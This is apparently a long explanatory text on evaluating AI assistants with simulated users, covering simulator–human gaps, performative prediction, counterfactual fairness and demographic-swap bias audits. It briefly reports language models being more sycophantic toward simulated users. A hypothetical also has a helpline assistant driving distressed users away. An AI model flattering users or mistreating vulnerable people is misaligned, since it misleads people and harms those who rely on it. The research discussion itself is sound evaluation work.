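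The error shrinks as a conversation reveals more about the user. If the next message is one that distressed users are 15 times as likely as other users to write, the chance that its sender is distressed is 96% under the old mix and 99% under the new one. The two mixes therefore give almost the same prediction. But the simulation will still contain too few conversations that reach this point.

If the logs record the kind of user, the developer can train the simulator to write as each kind, then sample the kinds in their new proportions. The label has to describe the user before the conversation starts, or it will introduce look-ahead bias. Alternatively, the developer can train on weighted logs. If the share of distressed users rises from 10% to 40%, each distressed user gets a weight of 4 and each routine user a weight of 2/3, which reduces 10,000 logged conversations to the equivalent of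 5,000 unweighted ones. If only 1% of the logged users had been distressed, reaching 40% would reduce the same 10,000 to the equivalent of about 610.

If a group makes up 0% of the logs, there are no records of it to reweight. Suppose the helpline used to turn away children under 13 but now admits them, and 5% of its replies go to them. If the rate for everyone else is 8.6 per 1,000, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8.2 to 58.2 per 1,000, depending on how the model responds to children. The charity can narrow this range by assuming that children resemble some group it has served, or by collecting new data, perhaps in a small supervised trial. A simulator built on a language model can write a child's messages because its training data include text by and about children. But it is also an assumption that those messages resemble what children would write to a helpline, and the charity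 cannot test it with the old logs.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Comparisons with real people show how far off such assumptions can be. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used retail tasks from τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service requests. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in the correct state and tells the customer everything required. The researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer with the same agent.

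The table gives the agent's success rate with each group. The calibration error, in parentheses, is the average gap, in percentage points, between success rates with simulated and real customers across the six levels.

| Participants | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% (13.0) | 52.2% (11.3) | 52.1% (14.5) | 50.6% (11.7) |
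| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% (18.9) | 39.9% (21.6) | 33.4% (20.5) | 39.4% (20.3) |
| India | 46.2% (18.9) | – | – | – |
| Kenya | 43.5% (15.6) | – | – | – |
| Nigeria | 43.7% (17.6) | – | – | – |

Because the tasks were evenly spread over the six levels, the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. That is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant.

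An accurate average can hide errors that cancel out. Across all the US participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. The gap between 0% and 31% comes partly from sorting tasks by only five runs, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five about a third of the time. The small number of runs cannot explain the difference between dialects, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

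A developer could reweight these figures for its own customers. If a tenth of them spoke African American Vernacular English and the rest Standard American English, the formula would give 0.9 × 50.6% + 0.1 × 39.4% = 49.5%. But all the participants who spoke the first dialect were Black and all those who spoke the second were White, so dialect may reflect other differences between the groups, as language did at the helpline. The study also used an older agent, GPT-4o, because it predates the test and so could not have trained on its tasks. The researchers did not check whether the gaps persist with other agents.

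The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones. Real customers more often caused the failure themselves, by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few failures caused by customers.

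*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested a newer agent, GPT-5.2, with 451 people in the United States, who worked through all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. Simulated customers were easier to help because they supplied details at once and stayed polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of the messages people wrote.

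The study's fidelity index averages six measures, of which four concern how customers write and react and only one concerns how often the agent succeeds. On that measure, GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points, compared with a difference of 8.1 points between separate groups of people doing the same tasks. GPT-4o was therefore almost as good a guide to success rates as another group of people, although its overall score was 71.2, compared with 92.7 for people. The overall index may be the wrong basis for choosing a simulator to forecast a rate.

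Making a simulator more realistic is difficult. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors, its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. It became less polite, as they had intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did.

### Conversations about feelings

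Unlike shopping tasks, most of what people say to a helpline has no fixed goal. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared open-ended conversations by asking 530 people in 52 countries to talk with four language models, without knowing which was which, and then rank them. GPT-4o received a profile of each participant and repeated the experiment as that person's simulated twin.

As a group, the twins ranked the four models in the same order as the people did, but an individual twin's favorite matched the real person's only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Twins also chose the first model in the prompt 45% of the time, while people chose the first model on the screen 24% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this bias did not favor any one model.

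The twins were also too similar to one another. The contrast with people was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real participants varied the most and their twins remained similar. Real users also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while the twins tended to stick to safe topics such as work-life balance. A simulator of this type tends to leave out rare kinds of conversation, which matter most to a helpline.

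The tested models were also more sycophantic (flattering or too quick to agree) with the twins than with people. In real conversations, a user's sycophancy in one turn predicted more sycophancy from the model in the next, but in conversations with twins it predicted less. Simulating these users would therefore give a wrong rate for sycophancy, and the error could grow as the conversation gets longer. Kirk and colleagues say that their simple method, which puts a profile in a prompt, does not represent the best that simulators can do.

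Developers already use simulated users to test how chatbots handle suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read simulated conversations and rated each user's risk. Of their 208 ratings, 71.6% matched the risk level in the simulator's instructions, and 53 of the 59 that didn't match were lower. A chatbot that passes such a test may therefore have faced milder cases than its developer intended.

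It is unclear what these conversations should resemble. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same test, notes that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. Local knowledge helps somewhat. For *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, researchers based their simulated users on real conversations and had teams in Kenya, South Africa and India check them. The researchers still found real conversations longer and more varied than simulated ones, and they recommend monitoring after release.

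### Simulators as tools for comparison

A simulator that gets every rate wrong may still rank models correctly, as it would if it halved every model's misbehavior rate. This is the best argument for simulators, and some evidence supports it. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations, with user ratings, in which people used nine language models for math tutoring or writing documents. They then had GPT-4o play the users and compared the models' ratings from the simulated conversations with those from the real ones.

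They grouped the conversations by model and by difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 averages per task. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human results was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. When the simulator also received a profile of each user's knowledge, preferences or style, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, and a real one cost $5 to $7. On the same data, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that simulators trained for the purpose gave ratings closer to people's than prompted ones did.

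Dou and colleagues drew each profile from the same conversation the simulator was meant to reproduce. A developer testing an unreleased model has profiles only of past users, so the correlations may be lower for a new population. Some profile entries, such as how well a student understood a concept, could also reflect the original model's help.

Repeating a comparison with a second simulator is a common check. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians? (2025)* found that models performed similarly whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek played the patient. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one simulator, but both simulators could be too cooperative in the same way.

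How models rank also depends on the user population. Suppose a rival to the helpline's logged model misbehaves in 0.5 of every 1,000 replies to routine users and 22 of every 1,000 replies to distressed users. If 10% of replies go to distressed users, the rival misbehaves less often overall, with 2.65 bad replies per 1,000 compared with 2.9 for the logged model. If 40% do, the rival misbehaves more often, with 9.1 per 1,000 compared with 8.6. Using a simulator that underrepresents distressed users could therefore lead to choosing the wrong model for the hospital's patients.

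A subtler problem is that two models may end up talking to different simulated people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health coaches tested on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. The simulator may then write as a serious athlete with the first coach and as someone less active with the second. If the second man is more satisfied, the reason may be that he is easier to please, rather than that his coach is better.

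A real randomized trial averages outcomes over P(X | L), where X is the user's hidden traits and L is the stated persona. This distribution is the same for both coaches. The simulation averages over P(X | A, L), where A is the coach, so the distribution of hidden traits can differ between coaches. A correct simulator would not have this problem, because when an assistant reads only the conversation, its replies contain no information about the user beyond what the user has written. But language models learn from text in which athletes tend to have technical conversations, and they reproduce that association.

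Lin and colleagues test for this drift by asking simulated users about things that no coach could change, such as their race or citizenship. They measure the distance between the two sets of answers:

distance = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

If 50% of the helpline's simulated users said they had children after talking to the logged model, and 30% said so after talking to the candidate, the distance would be 0.2. In a large real trial, the distance would be close to zero. The researchers found substantial drift in simulated opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films, though its size varied widely between models. Giving the persona traits relevant to the question usually reduced the drift. In the surveys, adding general demographic details such as region and income first made the drift worse for several models.

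They compared conversations with an agent told to praise a book or film to conversations with one told to criticize it. Two successive releases of one assistant would probably differ less, so the drift between them could be smaller. A developer can run the same test on its own simulator with little effort.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank the same way with people, that gives some support to the simulated comparison. The results by dialect suggest that the tests with people should also include each group of users the developer expects to serve.

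### When the release changes the population

In the examples so far, the new users arrived for reasons unrelated to the model. A release can also change who writes in and what they ask for. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that θ can affect both the mix of cases and the outcome in a given case. At the helpline, a better model could attract more distressed people and could also lead them to follow its advice without checking it.

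Suppose a candidate model halves the misbehavior rate for distressed users to 10 per 1,000 and leaves the rate for routine users at 1 per 1,000. With the old mix of replies, the charity forecasts an overall rate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per 1,000, down from 2.9. Then word spreads that the assistant is good in a crisis, and the share of replies to distressed users rises to 30%. The overall rate goes up to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 per 1,000, even though the model is at least as good as the old one for every kind of user.

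Publishing a forecast can have a similar effect. Suppose 40% of replies would go to distressed users if the published rate were zero, and this share falls by 5 percentage points for each 1 per 1,000 in the published rate. If the charity publishes 1.9, the share becomes 30.5% and the true rate 3.7. If it then publishes 3.7, some people stay away and the rate falls to 2.9. Repeating this process brings the rate closer to 3.2, the only forecast that would come true once published. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, and they prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model under certain conditions. In the helpline example, the forecasts settle because people respond weakly enough. If the share fell by 12 points for each 1 per 1,000, each new forecast would miss by more than the one before.

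The logged conversations are a sample from D for the logged model, so nobody can learn D(θ) for the candidate from them. Records of how the mix of users changed after earlier releases give some evidence, and so does a staged release, in which the developer admits users gradually and updates the forecast. A small trial may miss a change in the mix if people have not yet heard about the new model.

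An accurate forecast can still be a poor guide to whether a model is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can shape events and still be practically indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which raises the question of whether they are valuable. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning about a population from steering it. If the helpline's assistant treated distressed people so badly that they all stopped writing, its misbehavior rate would fall to 1 per 1,000, and a forecast of that rate would be correct. The charity would notice the problem only if it also counted how many distressed people still wrote in.

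## Counterfactual fairness: had the user belonged to another group

Besides changes in who writes in, the charity may worry that the model treats someone worse because of her group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines fairness with a counterfactual about a single case. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

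### The definition

Suppose the helpline's assistant decides which users to offer a call with a counselor. Its rule is counterfactually fair if, for every user, every other group a′ and every possible decision y:

P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the user's group (not the assistant's reply, as in earlier formulas), and X is everything else on record, including her messages. The values a and x are this user's actual group and record. Ŷₐ is the decision she gets in her actual group, and Ŷₐ′ is the decision she would get if an intervention changed her group to a′.

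The part after the bar is the same on both sides because it describes the real user. The evaluator infers her background factors from this description, then changes her group, which also changes everything the group affects, including what she would have written. The rule is fair to her if the probability of each decision stays the same.

Two simpler conditions need no causal model. *Demographic parity* requires each decision to occur at the same rate in every group: P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′). *Fairness through unawareness* requires only that the rule not take the group as an input.

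Demographic parity can hold even when individuals fare badly. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women write in, and 100 of each need a call. If the assistant offers calls to the 100 women in need and to 100 men picked at random, both groups have a rate of 10%. But a woman in need is certain to get a call, and she would have had a 10% chance if she had been a man. Kusner and colleagues add that a rule could have equal average effects under intervention and still favor half of the people and harm the other half, as in the swapped-users world.

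### Red cars and insurance

Unawareness can create unfairness where none existed. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict the cost of each driver's accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. With A for race, U for aggressiveness, X for the preference for red cars and Y for accident costs, the equations are:

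```
X = αA + βU
Y = γU
```

To put invented numbers on this, let α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 100. Half of drivers have A = 0 and half have A = 1. U has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Y is in dollars above or below the average cost. A least-squares regression on X alone has a slope of βγ·Var(U) / (α²·Var(A) + β²·Var(U)) = 100/2 = 50, and predicts 50(X − 1). A regression on both X and A predicts 100X − 200A. For two drivers of average aggressiveness (U = 0), this gives:

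| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for red cars, X | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction from X alone | −$50 | +$50 |
| Prediction from X and race | $0 | $0 |
| True expected cost | $0 | $0 |

The insurer that ignores race charges one of these drivers $100 more than the other for the same risk. The insurer that uses race can subtract race's contribution to the preference, which leaves 100U, the part that comes from aggressiveness.

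Including race works here only because race does not affect accidents. If it did, the regression would pass that effect on to the premium. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that group membership does not affect. In most problems these variables are not recorded, so the evaluator has to infer them using a causal model.

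### Predicting grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades using race, sex, earlier college grades and scores on the LSAT, the admission test. They believed that race and sex affect all of the recorded scores, so they could not use any of them directly. They built two causal models instead:

- In the knowledge model, a hidden variable called knowledge affects college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, as do race and sex. Knowledge itself is independent of race and sex. The predictor estimates each student's knowledge and uses nothing else.
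- In the additive model, each score is the sum of a part determined by race and sex and a personal remainder. The predictor uses the remainders for college grades and the LSAT.

| Predictor | Information used | Prediction error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Race, sex, college grades, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, additive model | Personal remainders | 0.918 |
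| Fair, knowledge model | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors were 5–6% larger than the full predictor's. The additive model makes stronger assumptions than the knowledge model, so the predictor can use more of the information in the scores.

The researchers tested whether the full and unaware predictors were unfair by fitting the knowledge model and using it to simulate students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full predictor's results and, to a lesser extent, the unaware predictor's. Changing sex made little difference, because in the fitted model sex barely affected the scores. These findings assume that the knowledge model is true.

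If race affects first-year grades, a predictor that has to leave out that effect will lose some accuracy. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers the objection that leaving it out doesn't help applicants. A student from a disadvantaged group may face the same obstacles after admission as before it, and a business owner whom customers avoid out of prejudice may still default on a loan. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, replies that institutions could share the burden of failure instead of turning such people away. At a helpline, leaving out a real difference in risk could mean missing people in danger, so a charity might reasonably decide to use everything it knows when assessing danger.

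### The same data can support opposite verdicts

Whether a rule is fair to someone depends on what her record would have looked like if she had belonged to another group, which nobody can observe. A construction by Silva, adapted here to the helpline, shows how much this matters. Suppose the charity scores how distressed each first message sounds. Men's scores average 40 and women's average 50, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The assistant offers a call to anyone who scores at least 15 points above the average for their own gender. It therefore offers calls to 6.7% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity.

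One man scores 60, 20 points above the men's average, and gets an offer. Whether he would have got one as a woman depends on the correlation between the score each person has as a man and the score the same person would have as a woman.

| Correlation between the two scores | His chance of an offer as a woman |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0 | 7% |

If the correlation is 1, he would have scored 70 as a woman, and the rule is fair to him. If it is 0, his real score gives no information about his score as a woman, and he would have had only the average woman's chance. As with the two coin worlds, every row is consistent with the same logs, and even an experiment that assigned gender at random would not distinguish them.

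The additive model for law students assumes that each student would have the same personal remainder whatever her race, which amounts to a correlation of 1 between her remainders under different races. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to refute, even with experimental data on every variable. They suggest treating causal models as provisional and mention a method for enforcing approximate fairness under several competing models at once.

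Models can also be wrong about hidden causes. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how much damage this could do. In their version of the law school example, race affects college grades and LSAT scores, and grades also affect LSAT scores. Their Model A assumes that the personal remainders of the two scores are independent. But a student's parents may have paid for tutoring that raised both. Model B therefore lets the remainders be correlated, up to a limit that the evaluator sets. The test has four steps:

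1. Fit a predictor that is fair according to Model A.
2. Use Model B to work out the scores each student would have had with a different race.
3. Compute the remainders from those scores with Model A's equations, and give them to the predictor.
4. Measure how much the predictions change.

The measure of unfairness is the average squared change:

unfairness = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(eᵢ) − f(eᵢ′)]²

Here f is the predictor, eᵢ denotes student i's actual remainders, and eᵢ′ denotes the remainders computed from the counterfactual scores. If Model A is true, eᵢ and eᵢ′ are equal and the unfairness is zero. With more than two scores, an algorithm searches for the combination of correlations that makes the unfairness largest.

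For the law students, unfairness generally grew with the strength of the correlation, and positive correlations increased it more than negative ones. It always stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. That comparison is loose, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's results, not by how much their predictions changed with race. Someone who knows the subject has to judge how strong a correlation is plausible, as with the cap Γ on hidden confounding.

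### Deciding which effects are unfair

The original definition treats every effect of the group as unfair, which can be too strict. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men who applied for graduate study and 35% of women. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it disappeared within departments. A woman who applied to such a department might have applied elsewhere had she been a man, so an admission rule based partly on the department fails the original test. Kusner and colleagues consider the rule acceptable if the choice of department was the applicant's own.

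Path-specific versions of the condition allow for this by dividing the causal paths from group to decision into fair and unfair ones. Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2024), in *Simulating Counterfactuals*, change the group but hold the non-protected variables that directly affect the outcome at their actual values. In their hiring example, a change of gender may change an applicant's first name but not her education, because education affects how well she does the job. People have to decide which paths are fair, since the causal diagram shows only which paths exist.

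Karvanen and colleagues use this version to audit predictors with hidden workings. The auditor specifies a causal model, including every equation and the distribution of every background factor. For each person, an algorithm draws many sets of background factors, keeps those that reproduce the person's record, uses them to recompute the record as if the person belonged to another group, and gives the result to the predictor.

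They demonstrated the method on three predictors of loan default, using their own causal model with 1,000 simulated applicants. For each applicant, they computed the probability of default under every combination of gender and ethnicity and subtracted the lowest from the highest.

| | Uses all variables | Leaves out gender and ethnicity | Uses only permitted direct causes of default |
|---|---|---|---|
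| Applicants with no difference at all | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Applicants with a difference below 0.01 | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Largest difference | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last predictor was certain to pass, because the test held all of its inputs fixed. The predictor in the middle column left out gender and ethnicity, but one applicant's predicted risk still varied by 25 percentage points, since other inputs, such as an address, can reveal them. The median difference was only 0.0003, so an audit that reported only the median would have missed the problem.

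Auditors rarely know the complete causal model. Karvanen and colleagues argue that the method is still useful because a fair predictor should be fair under any reasonable model, so failing under one is enough to raise concern. Passing is much weaker evidence of fairness, since the predictor might fail under another reasonable model that nobody tried.

### Is it just demographic parity?

This causal modeling would be unnecessary if counterfactual fairness only required equal rates across groups, as demographic parity does. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) offer proofs in both directions that the two criteria are basically equivalent.

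They first assume that a person's background factors are independent of her group. A counterfactually fair rule must then produce the same distribution of decisions in every group, which is demographic parity. For the converse, they take any rule that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the hidden background factor. Changing a person's group does not change this factor, so the decision stays the same and the rule counts as counterfactually fair.

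Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law school data. Two simple methods took an ordinary prediction, found the student's relative position within her own group, and moved her to the same relative position in the whole population. Their errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge model, 0.908 for the additive model and 0.881 for a predictor with no fairness constraint. The simple methods also kept students of the same race and sex in their original order, while the causal methods changed that order. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a stable order more transparent.

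Silva argues that neither direction holds in general. A counterfactually fair rule may use facts that differ between groups but aren't caused by group membership. For example, if the protected attribute is the language a user writes in, a rule based on her country of birth can be counterfactually fair, because changing her language would not change where she was born. Its decisions will still differ between language groups. Path-specific versions of the definition can also permit unequal rates between groups.

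The converse fails in the distress-score example, where the rule satisfies demographic parity but may be unfair to the man who scored 60. Silva objects that calling a rule's output a background factor does not make it a real cause of anything. He also questions why a fair predictor should preserve the order given by an unfair one.

Rosenblatt and Witter say that their converse lets the evaluator choose the causal model, and that a rule with equal rates can fail counterfactual fairness under a model fixed in advance. Read that way, the theorem is correct but shows only that the rule is counterfactually fair under some conceivable causal model. Silva points out that an opponent can equally well choose a model under which the rule is unfair.

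Their other result can be used to check the causal model. If the model implies that a predictor's inputs are independent of race and sex, it also implies that the predictions are, and this can be tested against data. In their tests, the additive model's predictions clearly differed between groups (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵), so at least one of its assumptions was wrong for these data. The knowledge model passed the test, but that does not prove it true.

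### Can someone's race change while the person stays the same?

Other critics doubt that the counterfactual makes sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the principle of independent mechanisms, which they call modularity. It holds that one mechanism can change while the rest stay the same. They use religion as an example. If a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection, modularity implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now.

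They say this is wrong because such practices are part of what makes Catholicism what it is. Removing them would leave something different, just as removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which behaves differently. They grant that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, but that does not change the category. They argue that sex works the same way. The association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of being male, so there is no "sex on its own" whose effect on admissions a diagram could isolate.

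Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what an evaluator changes when imagining someone as a different race. If race were a biological trait, the evaluator could imagine switching it, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to switch. If history and power created race, it is hard to see how it could change in one person while everything else about that person stayed fixed. They also argue that people can disagree about which imagined world is most similar to ours. One evaluator might keep a Latina applicant's neighborhood and school the same, while another might change both.

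Kusner and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. Researchers already vary one aspect, perceived race, by putting different names on identical job applications. Silva adds that the complexity of race does not rule out some aspect of it being a cause. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not share a single perception of race, and they want evaluators to state and justify the conception of race they use.

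The defense succeeds for specific aspects such as names, because an experimenter can change the name an employer reads. But changing the name does not show how the employer would have treated the applicant if she had grown up in another group and had a different education to put on the form. To answer that, an evaluator has to specify what else would have been different, and the critics are right that no dataset settles what those differences would be.

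### Swapping words in a prompt

Audits of language models usually take the same approach as the job-application studies. The auditor changes only a name or pronoun in a prompt and compares the replies. This measures the effect of those words, but not the effect of the user belonging to another group, because that user might have written a different message.

Suppose the helpline's assistant misses 2% of users in danger who say so openly and 10% of those who only hint at it, whatever their gender. Among users in danger, 80% of women say so openly but only 40% of men do. The assistant then misses 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% of the women and 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8% of the men. An auditor who changes "my husband" to "my wife" will find no effect, although the assistant misses men in danger almost twice as often, because the edit leaves the rest of the message unchanged. For the same reason,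 changing a name would not have revealed that customer-service agents had a lower success rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Comparing the real rates for men and women shows the gap between them, but not how any one man would have written as a woman. A user simulator could rewrite his message, but the result would depend on an assumption that can't be tested, like the one about the correlation between distress scores.

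Even the narrower question of how a model responds to a change in the words is easy to get wrong, because any edit changes the wording as well as the attribute the auditor cares about, and language models are sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

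They therefore compare each swap with a harmless edit of the same prompt. Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the swap. The share matters because a small Llama model's answers to one medical question flipped 6% of the time when paraphrases changed 5% of the prompt's tokens, and 14% of the time when they changed 60%. A simpler baseline adds an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt.

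They also compare ways of measuring the change. The flip rate counts only changed answers, so it misses a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. Jensen–Shannon divergence captures such shifts by comparing the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For the drop from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02. In simulations, such measures detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed. But they do not show the direction of a shift, so the researchers also use a regression that codes a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1.

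Yang and colleagues applied these methods to several existing audits:

- MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark, had suggested that gender and writing style influence models' medical decisions more than doctors'. The new analysis ran 120 tests on two Llama models, and only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. All 5 involved more colorful language and the smaller model. None involved gender.
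- Q-Pain tests for racial bias in decisions about pain treatment. Of five significant demographic effects in the repeated experiment, four had a matching significant effect from a harmless edit.
- DiscrimEval covers decisions such as loans. Changing the person's race, gender or age shifted the log-odds of a decision by up to 1, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. None of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from a paraphrase. The original study had found discrimination in a different model, Claude 2.0, so this does not contradict it.
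- Bias-in-Bios contains real professional biographies. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds that the model Qwen3-32B would label the person a professor instead of a nurse by about 0.5. The model was usually so confident that this changed few answers. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases.

The method can detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But MedPerturb has only 100 cases, so the analysis could have missed modest effects. Yang and colleagues also warn that some paraphrases may change a prompt's meaning, which would make the baseline too high and hide real effects.

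A model's decisions can be discriminatory even if swapping a person's group flips no more of them than a paraphrase does. Suppose each kind of edit flips 150 of 1,000 decisions about treatment. The paraphrases add treatment in 75 cases and remove it in 75, while changing the patient from male to female removes it in all 150, so women receive treatment 15 percentage points less often than men. An auditor concerned about a particular group should therefore test the direction of the change, as the regression does.

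The helpline could run such a test by replaying recorded prefixes in original, swapped and paraphrased versions. Because misbehavior is rare, the test would need a large sample. If a swap raised the misbehavior rate from 29 to 39 per 10,000, the charity would need about 53,000 independent replies to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It might need fewer if it used the same prefixes and random numbers for every version.

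## How far a simulated rate supports a risk estimate

Reproducing the old model's logs shows only that a simulator matches how people reacted to that model. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) work out how much such a test can establish. A digital twin is a simulation meant to predict how a real process, such as a patient's illness, will respond to different actions. The paper defines a twin as correct if it gives the right distribution of outcomes for every starting state and every sequence of actions.

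### Data can refute a simulator but not certify it

Logs do not show what would have happened to people under a sequence of actions they did not receive. Without further assumptions, even unlimited logs therefore cannot prove a twin correct. Cornish and colleagues instead look for predictions that no correct twin could make.

Suppose the helpline's logged model read case files that were not recorded and gave advice to 60% of users, and 10% of those advised came to harm. Manski's bounds, which assume nothing about why users got advice, put the harm rate if everyone had received it between 6% and 46%. A simulator that predicts 3% must be wrong, whatever the case files contained. Predictions of 8%, 20% and 45% all fall within the bounds, so the bounds can't be used to choose between them.

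Cornish and colleagues extend these bounds to subgroups that depend on what happens during treatment. A doctor might want to test a twin on patients whose blood pressure stays low throughout a four-hour treatment plan. Many real patients departed from the plan, and nobody knows what their blood pressure would have been if they had stayed on it. The test includes each patient whose blood pressure stayed low for as long as her treatment followed the plan. If she then departed from it, the test assigns her the most extreme outcome, so the bounds widen as more patients depart from the plan.

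The researchers applied the test to Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, using the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They used 5% of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses and tested them on the rest, correcting for the number of tests. Pulse's outputs conflicted with the records on 10 of 14 physiological quantities. Pulse failed 24 of 94 tests on blood chloride, which it set too low, and 21 of 94 on sodium, which it set too high. Developers can use results like these to find what to repair, and users can use them to decide which outputs to distrust.

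Comparing simulated patients directly with real ones can be misleading. In one case, Pulse's average bicarbonate levels were close to those of real patients who had received the same treatment, yet the test refuted Pulse's averages. In another, the averages were further apart, but Pulse's could still have been correct, because doctors might have chosen that treatment for unusual patients.

Part of this problem disappears when an assistant reads only the logged conversation, because no hidden confounder then influences its replies. Logs can then support a simulator's predictions about the kinds of reply that the logged model often gave. They still provide little evidence about other kinds of reply, and the refutation test is weak for those too. For example, conversations with five advice replies in a row are so rare in the helpline's logs that the bounds for a model that always gives advice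 would run from almost 0 to almost 100%, and hardly any simulator could fail the test.

### When good predictions justify trust

Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, is more willing to trust simulated outcomes if the simulator passes several tests. The simulated outcomes should match real ones for each treatment, first overall, then within groups of similar people, then for individuals. The simulated treatment effects should match those of a randomized trial. Finally, the evaluator should vary the assumptions that no data can check and see how much the conclusions change.

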